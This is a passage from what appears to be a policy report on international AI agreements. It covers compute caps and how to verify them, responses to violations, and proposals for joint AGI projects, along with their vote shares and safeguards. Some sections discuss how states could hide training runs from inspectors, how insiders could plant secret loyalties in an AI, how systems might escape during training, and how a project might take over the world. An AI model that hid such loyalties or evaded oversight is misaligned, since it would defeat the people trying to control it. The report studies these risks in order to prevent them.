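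A fixed expiry date also risks a sudden jump in capabilities. Companies that expected the limit to end could stockpile chips and plan their largest training runs for the day after it expired. Raising the cap in steps would soften this, but the steps would have to be small enough to allow for improvements in methods. If the cap tripled each year and better methods had the same effect as another tripling, the most capable permitted model would improve each year as though its compute had grown ninefold.

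The notice period has a similar weakness. It was designed for a world where catching up takes months of construction. If data centres full of chips already existed, as in Plan A, a state could announce its withdrawal and complete an intelligence explosion long before four or even twelve months had passed. Other states would be protected only if they could see that it had not started training early.

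## Checking compliance and responding to violations

Whether rivals can agree to limit AI depends largely on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. In a trust dilemma, inspections can give each side enough confidence to hold back. Inspections have to be quick as well as accurate, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model rivals may keep to a shared pace only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough.

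A cap on training compute is one of the easier rules to check because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and power. An inspector can follow the chips through these stages.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Inspectors could start by recording the serial number of each AI chip at the few factories that make them, then track the chip through testing and packaging to a data centre. A registry would then list each chip's owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale. This would show how many new chips exist and who has them, but not how they are used. The secrets at risk are mainly commercial, such as a manufacturer's output and customers.

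Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Using these figures, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Governments that can demand sales records should be able to trace more chips than researchers who rely on public sources.

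States would also search for undeclared data centres. Satellite images reveal those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because their cooling equipment is large. Smaller ones look much like hospitals or hotels from above. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that a deliberately hidden site could escape detection even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

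Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. MIRI's draft agreement sets it at 10²⁴ operations, and other proposals go as high as 10²⁷. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly the rate MIRI's figures imply, a site would reach the caps in the following times.

| H100 chips at the site | Would satellites reveal it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
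|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well hidden | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Satellites could help greatly to police a cap of 10²⁷, because a site that could break it within a year would need more than 30,000 chips. They would help little with a cap of 10²⁴. Enforcing a strict cap therefore depends on the chip registry, and above all on a complete initial count of existing chips. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

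At a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare a random sample with the registry and install cameras. They could also watch the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. This would show that the chips are where their owner says and are staying there. Inspections would also reveal the building's location, layout and security arrangements, which would help anyone planning to sabotage it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

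### What the chips are computing

A chip does similar arithmetic whether it is training a new model or running an old one, so a camera cannot show whether its owner is complying with a cap on training. Inspectors could read the code, which would work today, but Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures the code and model weights would be as secret as the location of nuclear weapons. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check compliance that reveal less to inspectors.

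One way to prevent large training runs while still letting AI models answer users' questions is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly share results, whereas a group of about 128 can answer questions with little outside contact. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, the limits might obstruct legitimate work with images and video, and they would lose their value if developers learned to train models with much less communication.

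A second way relies on records and works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves copies of the model, along with the data and settings needed to repeat each part of the run.
2. The operator gives inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" to each record. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the record but would expose any later change to it.
3. Inspectors choose some parts of the run at random, and the operator sends the records to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
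4. The neutral centre repeats those parts and reports only whether the results match.

Inspectors also have to add up all the computing the chips did and check that too little is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. In a month, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 26 times as many operations as MIRI's cap allows for one model. A forbidden run could therefore take up just 4% of the site's capacity, and inspectors who had accounted for 90% of that capacity could not rule one out. If the operator covered the run with false records, inspectors who reran 100 randomly chosen parts of the recorded work would have a 98% chance of including at least one falsified part.

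That figure assumes that rerunning the computation in a false record always exposes it, which nobody can yet guarantee. Even honest records may not match the amount of computation used. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The greatest risk to secrets is at the neutral data centre, where a leak could give a rival the model itself.

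Monitoring devices could do some of this continuously. Some leading chips already have security features, known as confidential computing, that can show what code ran without revealing the data. New chip features could do more, but Harack and colleagues expect them to take several years to design and spread. They also note that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust American-designed chips. Separate devices attached to the network may be easier to agree on, because the two countries could make them jointly, using older, simpler technology. Such devices were still at an early stage in June 2026, when *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offered a schematic design for one that would record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips.

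Scher and Thiergart estimated how much development each method needed.

| Method | Development time |
|---|---|
| Chip registry, counting chips on site, satellite images, records of training runs, limits on communication between chips | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Under 2 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | 1–5 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
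| Tamper-proof devices that monitor what chips do | 2–5 years |

Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, even if algorithms improve fast and developers spread training across many sites. Estimates for particular devices also assume that someone is doing the work, but they differ more. Harack and colleagues think some network devices might take only several months of focused work, while Scher and Thiergart allow one or two years to develop a tamper-proof device and another year to produce and install it.

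### Staff, spies and overlapping checks

People can also report violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so states could start using them soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that had chosen its staff for loyalty.

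Several imperfect layers can give good protection if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 98%. If the three technical layers succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that rely on people and intelligence, that chance would fall to 75%. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and the protection they give depends heavily on how far that is true.

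Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can expose secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power. A device that can report on every large computer could be used for surveillance, and one that can also switch computers off is more dangerous. They would therefore monitor only large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Evaluators inside the companies

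A milder form of inspection began inside AI companies in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

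The access has already produced useful findings. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Counting chips could not have shown this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they cannot check the main estimate themselves.

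Redactions would be a bigger problem between states. Anthropic cites information about compute and training as an example of what it cannot publish for commercial reasons, but a foreign inspector would need that information to check a cap. A company can also decide whom to admit and on what terms, whereas a treaty would give inspectors a right of entry. Evaluators at Anthropic also cannot learn whether the US government or another company has a secret project elsewhere.

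The evaluators' nationality may also affect whether other governments trust them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that assessments of American models rely mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American companies. A Chinese official has no more reason to accept METR's word than an American official would have to accept a Beijing institute's word about a Chinese model. Embedded evaluators could still help prepare for a treaty, for instance by testing monitoring devices at companies that volunteer.

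### What a compute cap leaves out

Better algorithms weaken the cap and also make verification harder. At the rate of improvement that MIRI assumes, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in a little over four years. Its site, which satellites can usually detect today, would by then fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden data centres would fail well before tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites would.

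Automating AI research creates a different gap, because companies can use existing models to find ways around the cap. Limits on communication between chips would not prevent this, since they are designed to let people keep running existing models. So one of the few methods available soon for checking what chips are doing would permit the activity that may now be speeding up AI the most.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods of checking limits on research, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations or their chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts with the necessary skills, to confirm that they are not working on a secret project. This would intrude on people's lives far more than counting chips would, and it may become less useful as AI replaces researchers. If each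 person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87% for a project of 200 people and 18% for a project of 20.

If AI systems did the inspecting, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, the two countries would first have to establish that neither had tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that methods designed against human cheats would work against superintelligent ones.

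### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The closest historical parallel to a compute cap is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States put off ratifying it, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the experiment as an example of rivals cooperating on verification in a way that helped arms control.

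The experiment let each side test its instruments on a known explosion before relying on them, without asking for the bomb's design. The United States and China could do something similar by each carrying out a permitted training run while the other's experts tried to measure its size. If the measurements were poor, both would learn this before giving anything up. Researchers from the two countries are already working on such questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to develop methods that both sides could trust, but cautions that the methods are at different stages of maturity.

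In other ways AI is harder to check than nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run leaves few signs outside the building. Physics also sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model, by contrast, keeps falling, and a month would be far too slow for a site that can reach MIRI's cap in 28 hours. After a violation, inspectors can lock up stolen plutonium if they find it, but can never be sure they have found every copy of a model.

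The IAEA also does most of its inspecting in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to open the most advanced work of the two strongest powers to inspection. The INF Treaty shows that superpowers will sometimes accept this for missiles, but missile plants, unlike AI infrastructure, do not also support a country's banks and hospitals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools one by one with possible equivalents for AI, which is more useful than calling for "an IAEA for AI."

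The agency's worst failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme for years while passing inspections at its declared sites. Inspectors discovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity. A compute agreement would repeat the mistake if it began with declared data centres and left the search for undeclared ones until later.

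### Responding to a violation

Studies of verification mostly stop at detection, but when inspectors flag a site, that is seldom proof of a violation. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. If their methods detect 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of innocent sites, they will flag about 11 sites, of which at most one is guilty. The usual first step is therefore to ask for an explanation and a special inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

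Consultation is dangerous because a cheating state can keep talking while its training run finishes. An agreement could therefore require the operator to switch off the suspected chips until inspectors have visited. This is possible now and fairly easy to confirm from the site's power supply. But a false alarm could then interrupt services that people depend on, and a government could raise false alarms to delay a competitor.

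If the violation is real, the other parties can publish the evidence. Finke thinks damage to its reputation would be the main thing keeping a great power in the agreement, since few material penalties would affect it much. Reputation matters less to a government that expects to gain a permanent advantage. Publishing the evidence may also reveal how intelligence agencies obtained it, which gives the agencies a reason to keep it secret.

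The next response is economic sanctions, which the United Nations Security Council could impose on most countries but not on the United States or China, because both can veto its decisions. Sanctions are also slow. After the Council first sanctioned North Korea for a nuclear test in 2006, the country carried out five more in the next 11 years. Sanctions on China or the United States would also hurt the countries that imposed them, and a sanctioned government that suffered heavily might decide it had nothing left to lose by racing openly.

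Refusing to sell chips to the violator is more precise. But it does not affect the chips the violator already has, and it encourages the violator to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the registry that verification depends on. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licences. This would allow a very fast response, but a government would be giving its rivals the power to shut down part of its economy. Finke assumes that no such system will be ready.

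The other parties could also stop observing the limit. Between two superpowers, this is probably the most credible threat, because neither needs anyone's permission to carry it out. It deters a state that prefers joint restraint to an open race, but not one that has already built a decisive lead in secret. Following through would also bring back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Sabotage and military force, which Scher and colleagues would allow, are the last resort. The evidence might be wrong, and an attack can make a government more determined. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its weapons programme and hid it from inspectors for a decade. Force is also a realistic threat mainly against weaker states. If the United States or China broke the agreement, an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war.

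## Building advanced AI in a joint project

Inspections and penalties are necessary because each party to an agreement could still gain by secretly getting ahead. States could remove part of that gain by building advanced AI together. In a joint project, several states own or govern a single organisation that develops the technology. Each member shares in the result, whichever country's engineers produce it.

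A member of a joint project that keeps its own project still has a reason to race, as does every state outside the joint project. The main designs therefore differ mostly in which countries can join and what happens to the companies that already build frontier AI. As of early December 2026, no joint project was building frontier AI.

### A shared laboratory

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI", a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies. A small coalition would start it and others would join. The members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to withstand attacks by the best-equipped states. They would then pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for going further. Once those steps were complete, they would combine computing power and trade secrets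 to build AI well beyond human level, and finally distribute weaker versions of it around the world. The order matters because a project that pooled capabilities first would have AI worth stealing before it could protect it.

Companies would take part from the start. They would test one another's models for faults, which competitors seldom do now, and later merge their most advanced work. Each staff member might know only some of the algorithms, so that a defector could not take everything to a rival. Brundage leaves open who would own the results, how members would vote and whether the project would do military work. He suggests that riskier decisions should need wider consent and that randomly chosen people might make some of them, partly because a country with a secret project of its own could use its vote to hold the others back.

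*Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a more detailed plan for a European version. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later, in tiers that protect sensitive technology. The project would be a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for public-private partnerships. Member countries would have the final say through a board of representatives, while two boards of independent experts would oversee its mission and its decisions to scale up and deploy systems. Companies would help pay for the project and could license its technology.

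CFG puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or about €11 billion a year. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so a project of this size would probably not lead the field. CFG also wants the project to make Europe more competitive, which would add another competitor in AI development, though good safety research would help everyone. European governments have agreed on a much smaller project, the public-private European Future AI Lab, which will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

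A joint project can end the race to build advanced AI only if nobody outside it is still racing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) therefore proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty. Member states would order cloud providers to refuse larger training runs and would deny chips to countries that stayed out. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, but would have to stop frontier work. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and go further only after proving them safe.

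Any state could join, but researchers would have to pass security checks, so many member states would share the benefits without seeing the research. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and cut off from the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such a site can keep secrets. That project hid its purpose from the American public but not from the Soviet Union, whose spies included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team.

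Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan for the world's only advanced AI. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, has world leaders and AI experts determine when further development is safe, but does not specify whose view prevails when they disagree.

### Projects led by the United States

Belfield doubts that the US government would join a project in which others could outvote it. In the allied public-private partnership he proposes, it would make the decisions and consult its allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. The allies could complain or leave, and leaving is a real threat because several of them are part of the chip supply chain. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services.

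The partnership would not ban private frontier AI, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it, so companies would have to join or use older chips. It would start with a single frontier training run as a pilot, and the members would then decide whether to pay for a larger one. Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' access to the technology depends on what they contribute. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

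In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving the allies votes. He models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite network in the 1960s. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and no member would train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Each member's votes would depend on its share in the project.

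| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the project's rules | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

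This balance is more fragile than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The only check left would be a requirement that the other founders consent, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits. The requirement would be easy to add, and he expects many of his details to be wrong.

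### Shares for everyone

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving the development of AGI to one or more companies. Citizens, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares, including governments that are rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the American one, would still regulate safety and could halt development. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, which would spread their data centres over several countries to make seizure harder.

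A company with shareholders worldwide is attractive mainly because property law already exists and investors trust it, so nobody has to wait for a treaty. Influential people in many countries would also have a financial reason to oppose its seizure or sabotage. Bostrom argues that such a company would be fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of company shares. The figure for an American state project would be 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, because 96% of the world's people would have none.

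That comparison covers wealth better than control. Bostrom suggests creating classes of shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and says founders and other key parties might receive the shares with the most votes. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these vote counts only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but founders have a strong incentive to keep their voting power.

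### The Baruch Plan, CERN and Intelsat

States have tried to share control of a powerful technology before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license safe uses. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system worked. The earlier American report that Baruch drew on had proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that if a state seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own. Baruch added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

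The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs, and it expected the authority to have a pro-American majority. It proposed to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls later, which Washington considered a request to disarm on trust. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. Stalin's own bomb project, which succeeded in August 1949, was already well under way, so he might have refused any terms.

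Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when no small country could afford the accelerators that physicists needed. Each member has one vote and pays according to its national income, and members can decide on each new machine separately. CERN shows that states can share an expensive facility for 70 years. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have little to steal or fight over. Even so, it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

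Intelsat is a closer precedent for AI because satellites had commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States chose to work with other countries although it could have built the satellite network alone. The United States wanted influence in developing countries, and it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would serve mainly rich countries. Congress passed the law needed for the project in August 1962, the first members signed an agreement two years later, and the satellites covered the globe by 1969.

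The United States began with about 60% of the votes and a guarantee that it would keep at least 50.5%. For the most important decisions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, which had to include some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could overrule the Europeans with their help. The agreement was temporary, and a new one in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

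| | Atomic energy in 1946 | CERN | Intelsat | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Decisive | Slight | Useful | Possibly decisive |
| Commercial value | Speculative | Slight | Large | Very large |
| Who could go it alone | The US, and soon the Soviet Union | No small European country | The US | American companies, with China some months behind |
| What a thief could take | Designs, but not bomb material | Nothing secret | Little of use without rockets | The finished model |
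| Outcome | No agreement | Shared control since 1954 | Shared control until privatisation in 2001 | Undecided |

Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes accept real limits on its control of a valuable technology. But MacAskill and Hadshar note that all sides expected America's technical lead to shrink, so Washington was trading away influence it would probably lose anyway. A lead in AI might grow instead. MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the country with half of the data centres might have no need to bargain. Intelsat's members could also tolerate the rival network that the Soviet Union set up in 1971, because it stayed small and posed no threat to them. A rival superintelligence might be a danger to everyone.

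### One project with no rival

The most serious objection to a joint project is that it might become a world government that nobody voted for. MacAskill and Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), though they favour a joint project. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what rules it follows and who may change them, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might run almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states and stop anyone from building a competitor. The board could choose to hand this power back, but nobody could force it to.

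This would require a very large intelligence explosion that did not depend on outside suppliers. If it happened, a joint project would face fewer external checks than a company or a single country. A government can take over a company that becomes too strong, and other countries can threaten a government, for instance by refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that such threats work less well against a consortium that has more military power and may include the entire chip supply chain. Its members would have to restrain one another.

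The member countries could fail to keep control of a joint project. A few engineers and officials with access to the training process might secretly make the AI loyal to themselves, without having to win a vote. The leading member might send soldiers into the data centres on its territory. The project might also make a mistake that nobody outside it knew enough to notice.

Competition between AI projects increases the risk from some mistakes and reduces it from others. If one escaped system could kill everyone, each extra project adds to the danger and makes it less likely that all developers will hold back. For errors that people can survive and correct, several projects may be better. If one project gave its AI subtly bad values or overlooked a better way to control it, a competitor using different methods might expose the fault. Merging all projects therefore makes most sense to those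 who expect the worst errors to be sudden and irreversible.

### Would the safeguards hold?

Most of the proposed safeguards divide control. In MacAskill's plan, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for switching off data centres. Several countries would regularly send coded messages to the data centres, and the chips would stop if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of six messages, any four countries could halt the project by withholding theirs, but three could not.

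Such rules make it hard to capture the project by legal means. If each of the nine governments had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, independently of the others, the chance that six or more did would be below one in 10,000. But the American government would not need a vote to occupy the data centres on American soil, which would have half of the project's computing power. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. The off-switch gives the other members a chance to respond, provided they notice in time and dare to use it against a nuclear-armed ally. Their own data centres would help in the same way as the scattered atomic plants in the 1946 proposal.

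Publishing the rules for the AI's behaviour is one safeguard against secret loyalties. MacAskill's draft says these rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, and classes them as a major decision. Publication would let outsiders object to a bad rule, but it could not show that engineers had trained the AI to follow the rules. Auditors would have to examine the training itself, and even they might miss a loyalty that the AI revealed only in rare circumstances.

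*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes checks for a US government project that a joint project could copy. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to block a new training run or wider permissions for an AI system. The people who estimate risks would be separate from those who manage them. Engineers could raise concerns anonymously through a channel required to resolve them, and urgent warnings would go directly to top leadership. These warnings are modeled on a US system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

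One advantage of a joint project is that each member government could send auditors whose jobs would not depend on the project's managers. But those governments would also be investors, and might not welcome a finding that delayed their returns.

Staged release would limit the harm from ordinary faults. Brundage would give the public weaker models and restricted remote access to the strongest one, and would publish the strongest model's weights only if society had become resilient enough. Staged release would not protect against a faction inside the project, which would have the strongest model before anyone else. It would also come too late if a system escaped during training or internal use, which Hastings-Woodhouse warns could happen.

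These measures would make a joint project harder to capture than a national one, which a single government could capture just by abandoning its own restraint. But they would not make a monopoly safe, because several of them work only while the weaker members can still resist the strongest, and a fast intelligence explosion could end that ability within months. Bostrom's plan avoids a single governing board by keeping the company and its host government as separate powers that can obstruct each other. However, both would be subject to one country's laws, and he concedes that a very successful AI company would be a tempting target for nationalisation.

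### Would pooling bring the danger closer?

Pooling talent and chips would probably also produce dangerous capabilities sooner. Brundage expects progress to speed up once companies merge their work, because each has discovered things the others have not. MacAskill favors funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He accepts that AGI would arrive earlier, but thinks this is worth it to have a developer with enough of a lead to stop and start when it needs to.

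Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rivals respond. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year, a joint project that made its run ten times larger would reach that scale about 20 months early. If rivals kept to their old pace, the project could use those 20 months for safety work before they caught up. But if they responded with larger runs, its lead would shrink and everyone would reach the dangerous stage sooner. Using the lead for safety would also require the project to choose to pause after an enormous investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without a joint project.

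Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium would have less need to hurry, since nobody else could legally train a competing system. It could wait for safety research, for years if necessary. It would also be the most exposed to hidden competitors, because one secret laboratory could overtake it while it waited.

### A Western project and China

A project of the United States and its allies would leave out China, the country best able to compete with it. Belfield would exclude China for fear of espionage and considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. MacAskill acknowledges that his coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. China would see its rivals merge their efforts, enlarge their training runs and perhaps keep the best chips for themselves. A bigger lead for the project would not necessarily discourage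 China from racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind may race even when the leader would rather pause.

Belfield replies that an allied project should frighten China less than a purely American one. A president could hardly persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking. The project would also have to tell its members when each training run began and how much computing power it used, and could pass some of this information to Beijing. That might well reduce China's fear of a sudden attack, but it would do little about its fear of permanent inferiority, which Belfield's plan would give it good reason to have.

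MacAskill would encourage China to join, though not as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But the terms are poor for China, which would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. Even if it bought the entire 23% on sale, the founders' 67% would be just enough to outvote it on every major decision. The Soviet Union rejected similar terms in 1946, when it had no bomb, and China is in a stronger position because its AI is only months behind. Bostrom would let China buy a large stake in an American company, but he expects China to continue its own programme anyway, because the US government could still refuse to sell it the best systems.

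Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could together champion the consortium they propose. Neither country would then be joining the other's project, but both would have to close their own frontier laboratories. They would first have to agree on who closes what and when, a question the American and Soviet governments could not settle for nuclear weapons in 1946.

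## Sharing the gains and the say

If the United States and China agreed to build advanced AI together, about 190 other states would still have to decide whether to help. Few could build a frontier system, but many could weaken the agreement by hosting a hidden data centre, overlooking chip smugglers or welcoming a company that wanted to escape the rules. Refusing such business costs money, so these states will probably want something in return.

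People with no part in building AI also share the danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She would face the same risk as everyone else if somebody built superintelligence, so they argue that fairness entitles her to part of the benefits if all goes well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a less idealistic reason for sharing: many international agreements are deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, roughly, users of a country's genetic resources pay for them. In an AI agreement, states without frontier AI would offer restraint and help with enforcement in exchange for a share of the benefits.

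*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three main motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow, making them less dependent on foreign technology, and serving the giver's own foreign policy. These motives can conflict, because a government that shares AI to win customers and allies may prefer that those countries stay dependent.

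### How a guaranteed share weakens the race

Sharing can also give rivals less reason to race. In the earlier example of two equal states, each racer brought a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that raced alone won 90% of the time. The winner got 1, the loser got 0, and a catastrophe cost both of them C. Suppose now that the winner has to hand over a share s, so that it keeps 1 − s and the loser gets s. The expected payoffs become:

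- **Both pause:** 0.5, as before, since each state is as likely to pay as to receive.
- **It races alone:** 0.765 − 0.68s − 0.15C.
- **It pauses while its rival races:** 0.085 + 0.68s − 0.15C.
- **Both race:** 0.361 − 0.2775C, as before.

The 0.68 is the difference between a lone racer's chance of winning safely (76.5%) and its chance of losing safely (8.5%). Sharing transfers 0.68s from a state that races alone to a state that pauses alone.

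| Loser's share | If the rival pauses, racing is better when C is below | If the rival races, racing is better when C is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| 10% | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.57 |

When C is 1 and the loser gets nothing, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if neither state becomes more afraid of AI, giving the loser a 20% share turns this into a trust dilemma, and with a 30% share each state does better to pause whatever its rival does.

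A promise to share the gains works only if both sides believe it. If both think there is only an even chance that the winner would pay, a promise of 20% is worth 10% to them, and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Money also cannot make up for everything a state might lose. A government that fears for its independence would want assurances about its security, which are harder to guarantee in advance than a payment.

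Dennis and colleagues warn that giving AI technology to a state that is behind could narrow the gap and tempt that state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Rivals can therefore share the earnings from AI more safely than the means of building it.

### Money, models, computing power and skills

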